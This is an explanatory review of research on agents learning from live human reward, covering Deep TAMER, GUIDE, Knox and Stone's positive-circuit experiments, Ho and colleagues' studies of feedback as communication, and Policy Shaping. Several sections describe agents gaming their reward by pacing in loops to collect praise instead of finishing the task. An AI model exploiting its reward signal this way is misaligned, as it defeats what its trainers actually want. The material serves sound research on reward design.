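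The network receives the two latest greyscale images of the game, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in all. A 15-minute session provides far too little feedback for the network to learn image processing from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained that part beforehand as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned from images recorded while the game ran with random moves, and it reduced each pair of images to 100 numbers. During the live session, only a small network that took these 100 numbers as input had to learn. It had one output for each of the four possible actions.

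Deep TAMER also had to learn more from each signal. TAMER used each labelled step once, whereas Deep TAMER learned from each new signal immediately, stored it in a replay buffer, and trained on stored feedback every 10 time steps. Trainers sent about one signal every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback.

Warnell and colleagues also changed the error that the model minimizes. The 2009 algorithm compared the reward with the weighted average of its predictions, while Deep TAMER compares the reward with each prediction separately:

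TAMER: [h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)]²

Deep TAMER: Σ cᵢ [h − Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)]²

Suppose three steps share a reward of +1 equally, and the model predicts 3, 0 and 0 for them. The average prediction is 1, so the error is zero and TAMER doesn't change the model. Deep TAMER lowers the first prediction and raises the other two. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to the idea that a reward applies to individual actions, but they didn't test the change by itself.

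Their main experiment used a uniform delay of up to 4 seconds, much longer than in the earlier studies. To test this choice, they had nine people train agents with it and eight with a distribution Knox and Stone suggested in 2009, which puts most of the credit within about a second of the press. The longer range worked better, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell, which happened 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that decided the throw.

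The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so the credit for one press was spread over about 76 steps, each receiving little more than 1%. These trainers mostly judged results, although TAMER assumes that they judge actions. The long window connected the result to the throw that caused it, as discounted future reward does in ordinary reinforcement learning. This worked only because each throw ended within seconds.

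In the main experiment, each of the nine trainers played two full games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end they had also passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three at least matched them. However, two games are a small sample of a person's ability, and the trainers had little practice at the game.

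Two deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the game's own score in the same 15 minutes. In earlier work, such methods still did poorly after 50 to 100 million training steps, and several scored only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points after days of training. Deep TAMER also beat the best previous method for this game, which had learned from human demonstrations. These were the strongest comparisons available in 2017, but they all come from a single game.

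Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, but the agents failed. Warnell and colleagues blame the linear model, which is plausible for pixel input. But the two methods also differed in their error measure and in how they used stored feedback, so we cannot attribute the gap to the neural network alone.

### Deep TAMER as a baseline

More recent studies have mostly used Deep TAMER as a baseline. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own method, also called GUIDE. They had 50 untrained adults, far more people than in the earlier experiments, give feedback for 10 minutes per task. They first had to adapt Deep TAMER to continuous actions, such as choosing any point on a map, because an agent cannot compare the predicted rewards of infinitely many actions one by one. In their version, a second network learns to propose the action for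 which the reward model predicts the most reward.

On a modified Bowling game, *GUIDE* and Deep TAMER did about equally well. In two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a moving opponent, *GUIDE* agents had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher, averaged over all 50 trainers. Both tasks require a series of moves before the agent achieves anything visible, so a myopic agent should have most trouble with them. But *GUIDE*'s trainers also rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse, while Deep TAMER's gave occasional positive or negative signals. *GUIDE* also added the game's own reward to the human feedback and used γ = 0.99. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

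The experiments ran on a software platform for research on human-AI teams. *CREW* (2024), which introduced the platform, also uses the continuous version of Deep TAMER and calls the original a "well-established baseline".

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) questions the assumption that a trainer's scores mean the same thing throughout a session. It builds on *GUIDE*, which, like TAMER, trains a model to predict the score for each moment. *Pref-GUIDE* argues that people's standards shift, so an early score may not be comparable with a later one. It therefore turns scores given close together into comparisons. Knox and Stone had anticipated the problem in 2009, when they called the trainer's reward function a moving target, but they relied on the model to track the changes.

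Others now use TAMER mainly as a reference point. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) takes it as background for a study of how a robot's appearance relates to people's bias towards positive feedback. Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" methods. But Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that human reward is not an exact replacement for a programmed reward function, because it already labels the right action and the agent does not need to add it up over time.

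## Reward loops in agents that maximize future human reward

A TAMER agent considers only the next reward. An agent with a higher discount factor also counts later rewards, so if its trainer is generous, it can expect more reward from putting off the end of a task than from finishing it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that starts and ends in the same state and brings more reward than punishment. The agent can repeat it for as long as the episode lasts. Programmers who added shaping rewards had encountered such loops in the 1990s, and Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers, most of whom give more reward than punishment.

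### Pacing in a corridor

A corridor has three squares, A, B and C, and a goal just beyond C. The agent can step forward or back, except at A, where it can only step forward. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward, including the step into the goal, and nothing for a step back. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

At C, the agent can finish and earn 1. It can also step back to B, forward to C, back to B and so on forever, which earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With discounting, that stream is worth

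γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.5 this comes to 0.67, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 4.74, so the agent turns back. The two choices have equal value when γ² + γ = 1, so the agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.618.

The trainer can stop the pacing either by rewarding the final step enough that finishing is worth more than pacing, or by punishing each backward step by some amount p. The punishment lowers the value of pacing to (γ − p)/(1 − γ²), which is below 1 when p is greater than γ + γ² − 1.

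| γ | Value of pacing from C, which the reward for the last step must exceed | Punishment that each backward step must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

If each key press counts as 1, two quick presses at the goal are enough to make finishing better than looping at a discount factor of γ = 0.7. The trainer needs five presses at γ = 0.9 and fifty at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no finite reward for finishing is enough, because the agent can collect reward from the loop forever but only once from the goal. Punishment remains practical at every discount factor, but the trainer has to punish a step back about as strongly as she rewards a step forward.

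The loop is even more attractive in a larger task, where the goal is further away. Kermitbot needs 19 moves to reach the water. If each move brings +1, the whole route is worth about 17.4 at γ = 0.99, while stepping forward and back near the start is worth about 50. A maze also contains many possible loops, and even a single move can be one, because a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is. The trainer has to keep all these loops from being rewarding. Knox and Stone suspect that this is "severely unnatural" for people, even when they try to adapt to the agent.

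A programmer can design rewards that rule out loops. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that, for programmed rewards that depend on a progress score before and after each step, no loop yields net reward if and only if the reward equals some function of the score after the step minus the same function of the score before it. In the corridor, a reward of this kind that gives +1 for a step forward must give −1 for the step back, a balance that trainers who seldom punish do not maintain.

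### Low discount factors in earlier systems

Before these experiments, nobody seems to have noted that projects with human trainers used such low discount factors. Knox and Stone had to write to other researchers to learn three of the values.

Knox and Stone think positive circuits justify this trend. Apart from TAMER, though, only two of the earlier projects had episodic tasks: Sophie's Kitchen, with γ = 0.75, and a robot trained by voice, with γ = 0.9. A low γ could have helped in those two, since two presses at the goal are still enough in the corridor when γ = 0.75. The other four projects, with γ ranging from 0.7 for Cobot to 0.99 for the prosthetic arm, had continuing tasks, which have no final state for the agent to avoid, so their designers must have chosen γ for some other reason or for no particular reason.

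### More reward and worse driving in mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested their argument on the training logs of 19 people from the 2009 mountain car study. They fitted a reward model to each person's logs and used it as a fixed reward function for a new agent. The agent learned with a version of Sarsa(λ) that looks up to three steps ahead. They repeated this at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent ran for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

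At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using all 400 steps in each of the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them led to the same result. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each kept driving through roughly the same circuit of states.

With γ = 1, these agents drove well for a while, some much longer than others, and then quickly dropped to the worst possible score. Stopping the experiment before the drop would have made the method look successful.

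The comparison isolates the discount factor, because the trainer's reward model stays the same while γ changes. But as Knox and Stone point out, the 19 people had been training myopic agents and might have given different rewards to a car that drove in circles. The way Knox and Stone fitted the models may also have exaggerated the effect, because moves that received no feedback did not pull the predictions down towards zero.

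### VI-TAMER

To let trainers respond to a looping agent, Knox and Stone needed one that could plan with their rewards during the session. They built VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's credit assignment and reward model but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard planning method. The agent has a complete map of the maze, so it knows where every move leads. For each square s it repeatedly computes

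V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where Ĥ(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for the action and s′ is the square to which the action leads. One pass over all the squares is called a sweep. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, starting from values of zero and computing each sweep from the results of the one before, the numbers develop like this:

| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Better move at C |
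|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | forward to the goal |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 | forward to the goal |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.9 | 1.71 | back to B |
| after many sweeps | 5.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 | back to B |

By the third sweep, the agent looks far enough ahead to prefer a detour. Stepping back to B, forward to C and then into the goal is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, while going straight into the goal is worth 1. Further sweeps add a second detour, then a third, until the plan no longer includes the goal.

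Kermitbot's software swept over the 30 squares once every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move. Each press changed the reward model, and the values adjusted within a few moves, so the robot was always close to the best policy for the reward it had been given so far. If it failed to find the water, Knox and Stone could attribute the failure to the learning objective rather than to poor planning. With γ = 0, VI-TAMER is a TAMER agent.

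### Five discount factors in the maze

For the first maze experiment, Knox and Stone recruited ten trainers for each of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. After they removed faulty logs and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. The task was episodic, and the robot was fully successful if it reached the water five times within 300 moves.

Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was large at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and smaller but still significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325), while the difference at γ = 0.7 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4444). Given the group sizes, these p-values imply that all ten robots with γ = 0 were fully successful, along with seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at γ = 1.

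The robots that did worst had received the most favourable feedback. At each discount factor γ, Knox and Stone found that a threshold ratio of positive to negative reward separated all the robots that never reached the water, whose trainers' ratios were above it, from the rest. The threshold fell as γ rose, so when robots gave more weight to future reward, trainers could give less praise relative to punishment before the robots failed. If praise followed good behaviour, the successful robots should have had the higher ratios.

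Trainers who succeeded at high discount factors gave much more punishment than those who succeeded at low ones. Knox and Stone see two likely causes. Generous trainers failed at high discount factors, which left harsher trainers in the successful group, and others became harsher when they saw what their robot was doing. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's reward model for loops with positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). Even among trainers whose feedback was negative overall, half had created one. One generously rewarded pair of squares is enough to create a loop, however much the trainer punished the agent elsewhere.

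The count of 35 is the number of robots that would have avoided the water if they had maximized reward with γ = 1. Most of them had a lower γ, and not all of them got stuck. The seven models without a positive circuit came from one trainer at γ = 0.7 and two each at 0.9, 0.99 and 1. All ten models from the myopic group therefore contained a positive circuit, but all ten robots still reached the water because they never looked far enough ahead to exploit the circuit.

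### Why all-negative reward is no general fix

If every reward is negative, an agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop, and it does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. A designer could make every reward negative by subtracting a constant from each reward signal the trainer sends. Knox and Stone reject this idea because it would work only if every way of ending the episode were good.

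If there is a pit behind square A in the corridor, stepping back from A also ends the episode. With a reward of −1 for every step and γ = 0.9, an agent at A loses 1 by jumping into the pit and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by walking to the goal, so it jumps. In many real tasks, failure can also come much sooner than success, as when a car crashes before it arrives. To prevent the agent from choosing failure, the designer would have to know in advance which end states are goals, and the trainer could no longer decide that herself.

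Dropping positive feedback to avoid positive circuits also discards information, because trainers use reward and punishment in different ways. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of feedback that people give without deliberate signals, acknowledges the case for dropping positive feedback but suggests that complex tasks with abstract goals may be harder to learn without it. The survey leaves that question to future experiments.

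Another possibility is to change how the agent values the time after an episode ends. The standard calculation assigns that time zero reward, so a robot that receives frequent praise loses future reward by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone suggest that a positive value might be more natural, because an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to start another rewarding one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) raises the same doubt about rewards learned from people's preferences, since people judging behaviour may not assign zero value to the time after the task. Knox and Stone let the agent continue to earn reward after the goal rather than testing a fixed bonus.

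### Making the goal a way back to more reward

Suppose that the step from C into the goal now takes the agent straight back to A, and that the task never ends. Every step forward still brings +1, so with γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps moving forward earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Pacing between B and C is still worth 4.74. The agent now earns more by going to the goal than by pacing, even though the trainer has not changed her feedback.

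The change works because adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best in an episodic task, but not in a continuing task with γ below 1. If another trainer gives 0 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, her agent finishes at every discount factor. Adding 1 to all her rewards produces those of the first trainer, whose agent paces. In the episodic task, the extra 1 per step favours policies that keep the episode going. In the continuing task, it adds 1/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same. A trainer who is generous overall then does no harm, as long as she rewards good moves more than bad ones.

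Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), repeated the maze experiment with a continuing task and a larger group of 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, the best rate of any group. So did 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1, where the total reward has no limit and the standard theory breaks down. None of the differences between groups was significant at the 5% level, though the gap between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.0574).

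The link between praise and failure also disappeared. For γ of 0.9 or less, robots that received more favourable feedback did better, as one would expect if people reward good behaviour. At the two highest values of γ, there was no significant relation. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent from live human reward alone.

Alone, this experiment is weaker evidence about the difference between episodic and continuing tasks than about the discount factor. Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to discount factors, but they ran the episodic and continuing versions at different times with different people. Their later experiment with a pit removed this doubt by randomly assigning trainers to the two versions.

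### What far-sighted agents learned

Because the success rates are similar and γ = 0 is much simpler, a designer has little reason to prefer γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone therefore tested whether the far-sighted robots had learned anything beyond the route. They took only robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves, stopped the training, and changed the situation.

In one test, the robot started from each of ten squares off the shortest route and had 100 moves to find the water. Robots trained with higher discount factors succeeded more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from every one of the ten squares. However, some of these robots may have had more practice in those squares, because the discount factor also affects where a robot goes during training.

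The other test blocked the shortest route two squares before the water. Knox and Stone set the predicted reward for driving into the obstacle to zero, since the trainer had never judged such a move. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way around within 100 moves. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, but none did at γ = 0 or 0.7. These results confirm the expected weakness of TAMER agents when an obstacle blocks their route.

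Knox and Stone read both tests as evidence that far-sighted agents learn about the goal itself, and hope that such an agent might one day find a better policy than its trainer had in mind. The detours also support a more modest reading. In the continuing task, reaching the water returns the robot to the start of a heavily rewarded route. The robot could cross unrewarded squares just to get back to that route, even if the reward model predicted no special reward for the water. It also had a complete map, so it did not have to learn from the trainer where the other corridors led. More than half of the best-trained group still failed the blocked-route test.

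### When the agent updates mainly nearby states

VI-TAMER can update the value of every square 40 times per move because there are only 30 squares. Most tasks have far too many states for this. Common reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) concentrate on the states the agent visits or could soon reach. This saves computation, but it partly brings back the problem with positive reward, even in a continuing task.

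To study this, Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER. At each move, it simulates many 40-step paths from the robot's current position and updates value estimates only for the actions on those paths. It chooses the paths with a tree search method that had worked well in the game of Go. The reward model, the maze and the discount factor of 0.99 stayed the same.

In the continuing task, robots with full sweeps first reached the water after a median of 70 moves, compared with 250 for robots with local updates. The means were 93 moves (22 trainers) and 272 moves (19 trainers). Far fewer of the robots with local updates reached the water ten times within the session's 450 moves (p = 0.0001).

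They also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per move against 4,800 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much. With four possible actions at every step, the number of paths grows so fast that four times as many updates would extend the depth searched completely by less than one step.

In their explanation, all values start at zero. When the trainer mostly gives positive reward, each update tends to raise a square's value, so squares near the robot gain value while distant squares stay at zero. Suppose praise has raised the value of the familiar squares to 40. A full sweep gives an unvisited neighbour a value of at least 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, because the robot could always step back, and a press or two is then enough to draw the robot there. If the search has not updated that neighbour, its value is still 0, and moving there looks like a loss of 40. The robot therefore stays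 in familiar territory, where it collects more praise and makes more updates. The trainer cannot reward moves close to the water because the robot never makes them.

Knox and Stone checked this by replaying four training logs through both algorithms. With local updates, many squares far from the robot's path were never updated and still had a value of zero.

The usual way to make an agent explore is to start with high values, so that everything untried looks attractive. This causes problems with a live trainer. The agent would try nearly everything before settling down, including moves the trainer had clearly punished, so it would seem to ignore her. The reward model also changes throughout the session. If the agent resets its values to a high level after each change, it loses what it has worked out. If it sets them high only once, the effect wears off before later changes. In their 2014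 article, Knox and Stone consider starting the reward model near the trainer's average reward, a milder version that they did not test.

When updates were local, making the task continuing had no clear effect on overall success, but it may have made good behaviour last longer. Of 11 robots in the continuing task that completed an early run in the fewest possible moves, 4 later behaved worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task. Trainers probably praised a robot more after a perfect run, which would make an episodic robot more reluctant to finish. With so few robots, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0923).

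The result was clearer in mountain car. Knox and Stone reran the 19 old reward models with Sarsa(λ), which also updates mainly the states it visits, but sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top and let reward keep accumulating. This continuing version did better than the original at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99, but it still performed poorly above 0.9. Its best average, at γ = 0.7, was about 8 steps better than a myopic agent's, which was not a significant difference.

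### Adding a pit to the maze

All these tasks could end only in success. In their last maze experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the water and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. In the episodic version, both the pit and the water ended the episode, and in the continuing version both led back to the start. The 59 trainers formed four groups, one for each combination of task version and update method (full sweeps or local updates), all with γ = 0.99.

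The group with full sweeps and a continuing task did best. It did better than the group with full sweeps and an episodic task on every measure: how many robots reached the water ten times (p < 0.0001), how many runs they completed, and how soon they first found the water. It also did better than the group with local updates and a continuing task, but only the time to first find the water differed significantly at the 5% level.

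In the episodic version, more of the robots with local updates than of those with full sweeps reached the water ten times (p = 0.0365), but they were not significantly faster to find it the first time. Knox and Stone suspect that the robots with local updates got trapped less often because their weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits. If so, planning less effectively for an unsuitable objective helped them do the trainer's task.

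Knox and Stone had also expected the pit to widen the advantage of continuing tasks for robots with local updates, because trainers could no longer succeed in the episodic version by punishing everything, but it did not. In both versions of the task, though, robots with local updates did better overall than those in the maze without a pit. Knox and Stone suggest that the pit may have served as a halfway goal, because robots went to it early, received feedback on the squares around it, and could then use that experience to get further. They hesitate to draw strong conclusions from this comparison, partly because the two experiments had different trainers.

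### Knox and Stone's recommendation

Knox and Stone advised that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing, even if it naturally ends. For practical applications at the time, they favoured myopic learning because local updates would be hard to avoid in a realistic task. They recommended far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research direction. *MONA* (2025) later chose myopic optimization to stop agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps, and relied on the foresight of the person or system giving approval.

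The evidence for this advice comes from two small tasks. Kermitbot's maze has 30 squares, its moves are deterministic, and the robot knows the map before training starts. Some groups in the first experiment had only seven trainers. Knox and Stone warn that different keys, reward values, instructions, algorithms or tasks might give qualitatively different results. One such change appeared in their own experiments, where the approach that worked best with full sweeps lost much of its advantage when the agent updated mainly nearby squares.

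*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) tested the effect of reward loops more widely, in 1,080 runs across 90 small tasks, using reward functions learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Whether the highest-reward loop had a positive total strongly predicted how well the resulting agents performed, because when the total is positive, the policy that maximizes reward repeats the loop forever and never finishes the task. A program generated the comparisons, so the results cannot show how often human trainers would create such a loop.

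## Feedback as a message about the correct action

Knox and Stone dealt with reward loops by changing how far ahead the agent looks or when its task ends, but the agent still aimed to collect human reward. People may not offer reward as something to collect. When parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet, he could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or he could take the candy as a sign that using the toilet is right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), call the first use of reward reinforcement and the second communication, and tested which one fits how people teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues had already stated the communication hypothesis and reported two of the experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015).

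### Two kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues describe one learner for each hypothesis. The reward-maximizing learner resembles the far-sighted agents of the maze experiments. It takes the action with the highest Q, where f is the trainer's feedback:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + the largest expected value, over all policies, of (γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …)

The action-signaling learner assumes that the trainer has a target policy π* in mind, which gives the correct action in every state. It starts with a probability P(π*) for each policy she might want and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that best predict the evidence:

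P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor after the first is the probability that a trainer with target π* would have responded to that action as the real trainer did. In the simplest case, a trainer with target π* rewards actions that match π* and punishes the rest. For each available action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the target policies that include it, then takes the action with the largest total.

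If the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, both learners end up doing the same thing. Ho and colleagues therefore used a task with several steps on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. The trainer wants it to walk up two tiles and then right two tiles, avoiding the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

Suppose she gives +1 for each step along this route and for leaving the garden, and −1 for each step onto a garden tile. An action-signaling learner can work out the route from this feedback. But a dog that goes up, up, right, down, down and left returns to where it started with four rewards and two punishments, a net reward of +2. A reward-maximizing dog with a high enough discount factor would keep repeating this loop and never enter the house.

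A trainer who expects her dog to maximize reward must praise the intermediate steps less or punish the detours more, so that the dog can't earn net reward by repeating a loop. If she expects the dog to work out what she wants, the loop does no harm.

### Judging single steps

In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk judged 24 steps, one for every possible move on the grid, each made by a different dog. They answered with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The software coded the answers from −1 to 1.

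Thirty-six of the 39 trainers created at least one loop with a net gain for the dog. The six-step loop through the garden earned an average of +1.20. To check whether the trainers thought that a scolding hurts much more than praise pleases, Ho and colleagues also asked what a dog would prefer. Thirty-five people answered that it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. In their 2015 analysis of the same data, they found only one person whose feedback suited a reward-maximizing learner.

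In this task, even a trainer who rewards and punishes equally can create a loop, because a loop may contain more approved steps than disapproved ones. The average response over all 24 steps was −0.03, so reward and punishment were almost exactly balanced. Knox and Stone had connected loops to trainers who reward more than they punish, but an excess of reward does not explain these loops.

The trainers followed two main patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest these trainers wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed the dog could tell path from garden.

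Neither hypothesis predicted this second pattern. It is evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis because it creates the easiest loops, in which the dog only has to walk back and forth. But it would also mislead a learner that takes every reward to mean "that was the correct step".

The slider mixed physical rewards and punishments with words, and people might use the two differently, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a physical scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and half used a verbal scale with only degrees of scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

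### A dog that improves

Trainers might still remove the loops later by withdrawing praise once the dog knows the way. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight "days" of up to six steps each. The dog made the same moves for everyone, whatever feedback they gave. It first moved at random, walked the route perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. The trainers did not notice that their feedback had no effect, and all rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive.

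Praise for the correct steps declined over the days, but on day 8 the loop still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total.

A longer version, with 41 people, had seven perfect days before the loop. The loop earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.15). Ho and colleagues point out that trainers were still praising the intermediate steps and that other loops may have remained. But the result is also hard to explain with the simple communication model. If praise only means "correct", a trainer has no reason to give less of it on day 12 than on day 3 for an equally correct step.

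### When the learner exploits the loop

None of these dogs learned from the feedback, so no trainer had yet seen a dog exploit her praise. In the last three experiments, 540 people (180 per experiment) trained programs that did learn. Each person trained one learner for ten days of up to ten steps each. There were six kinds of learner. Two were action-signaling and four maximized reward. Two of the reward maximizers planned with a map of the grid, and the other two learned by trial and error.

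Ho and colleagues first used simulated trainers to check whether all six could learn the task in the time available. All six did when the trainer rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

People taught all six learners to keep to the path, but only the action-signaling learners reliably went into the house. The others turned back to earn more praise. In the first of the three experiments, trainers had less success with the learners that planned than with those that learned by trial and error, although planning is the better way to maximize reward. The action-signaling learners still did better when the dogs made no random moves, which made their intentions easier to see, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

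Trainers did not remove the loops once learners exploited them. Trainers trying to do so would have cut their praise for the intermediate steps more sharply with reward-maximizing learners than with action-signaling learners. In the first experiment, they praised these steps about equally with both (p = 0.86), and praised planning learners slightly more than trial-and-error learners. In the second, they praised the later steps slightly more with reward-maximizing learners. The third showed no detectable difference.

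That comparison covers only praise for correct steps, but a trainer can also break a loop by punishing the steps that lead back. Some of Knox and Stone's maze trainers may have done that. If Ho's trainers tried it, they did not punish enough to stop the learners from turning back. They also had at most 100 steps to understand a program that nobody had explained to them. The experiments are strong evidence that people start out using feedback to communicate and do not soon stop, but weaker evidence about what people would do with more practice.

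### What a learner can infer from praise

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners also have good reason to treat praise as information. They distinguish reward, which is how good an experience is in itself, from value, which includes the later rewards an action leads to. Suppose a trainer feeds a pigeon for each step towards a button. If the pigeon treats the food as a reward to maximize, it may pace back and forth to earn more. If it treats the food as a sign that the step has value, it can infer that the button probably leads to something good, and the trainer does not have to punish every step back.

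Lessons may also last longer when the learner treats feedback as a message rather than a reward. In another of their examples, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue when he is away. If she takes his praise to mean that sharing leads to something she wants, such as lasting friendships, she can continue without him. She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, a change Ho and colleagues call a reward update.

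To learn this way, she has to work out what her father has in mind, which is harder than noticing what earns praise. The argument is about how people should learn, and it relies more on examples than on tests. Their 2019 experiments studied only teachers, so they don't show whether real children and dogs interpret praise as communication.

TAMER predicts how much reward a trainer will give. A program that instead infers which action is correct needs explicit assumptions about how often trainers make mistakes and when they respond.

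### Policy Shaping

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats every signal as a label marking an action "right" or "wrong". It assumes that each label is accurate with probability C, the trainer's consistency, and that before any feedback an action is as likely to be correct as not.

Suppose an action has received p rewards and n punishments. If it is correct, the probability of that record is C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is incorrect, the probability is (1 − C)^p × C^n. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two. After cancelling what they have in common, only the difference Δ = p − n matters:

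P(correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. Five rewards and two punishments give the same result as three rewards alone.

| Consistency C | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

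A trainer with C = 0.5 presses at random, so the agent learns nothing from her feedback. Silence leaves Δ unchanged. The agent never adds up labels from different states, so it gains nothing by walking in a circle.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting the labels still turns them into values. Counting does produce a number, but the agent uses it only to decide how sure it is about one action in one state, and that certainty cannot exceed 1 however many labels the trainer gives.

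This formula allows several actions in a state to be correct. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one is, so a reward for one action counts against the others. Each action's weight is then C^Δ multiplied by (1 − C) to the power of the other actions' combined Δ. For example, if an agent at a junction can only go left (Δ = 2) or right (Δ = 1) and C = 0.8, the weights are 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 for left and 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for right. Dividing left's weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.8 that left is correct. The first formula, which treats each action separately, would give 0.94 for left and 0.8 for right.

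Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The agents also learned from the game's score, and a program gave the comments in place of a human trainer. When the program commented on every action and made no mistakes, agents using Policy Shaping learned much faster than agents that received the same comments as extra reward. When it commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, agents using Policy Shaping still learned faster in Frogger but not in Pac-Man. Converting comments into large rewards could also trap the Frogger agent in endless loops.

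The designer has to estimate C. When the true consistency was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent almost ignore its trainer. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, uses a neural network to extend the method to tasks with too many states to count labels for each, and also tests it in simulation.

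In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers, who judged the moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The algorithm used the formula that allows several correct actions, with C set to 0.7. The table gives the agents' average scores over 1,000 training games on two boards.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
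|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
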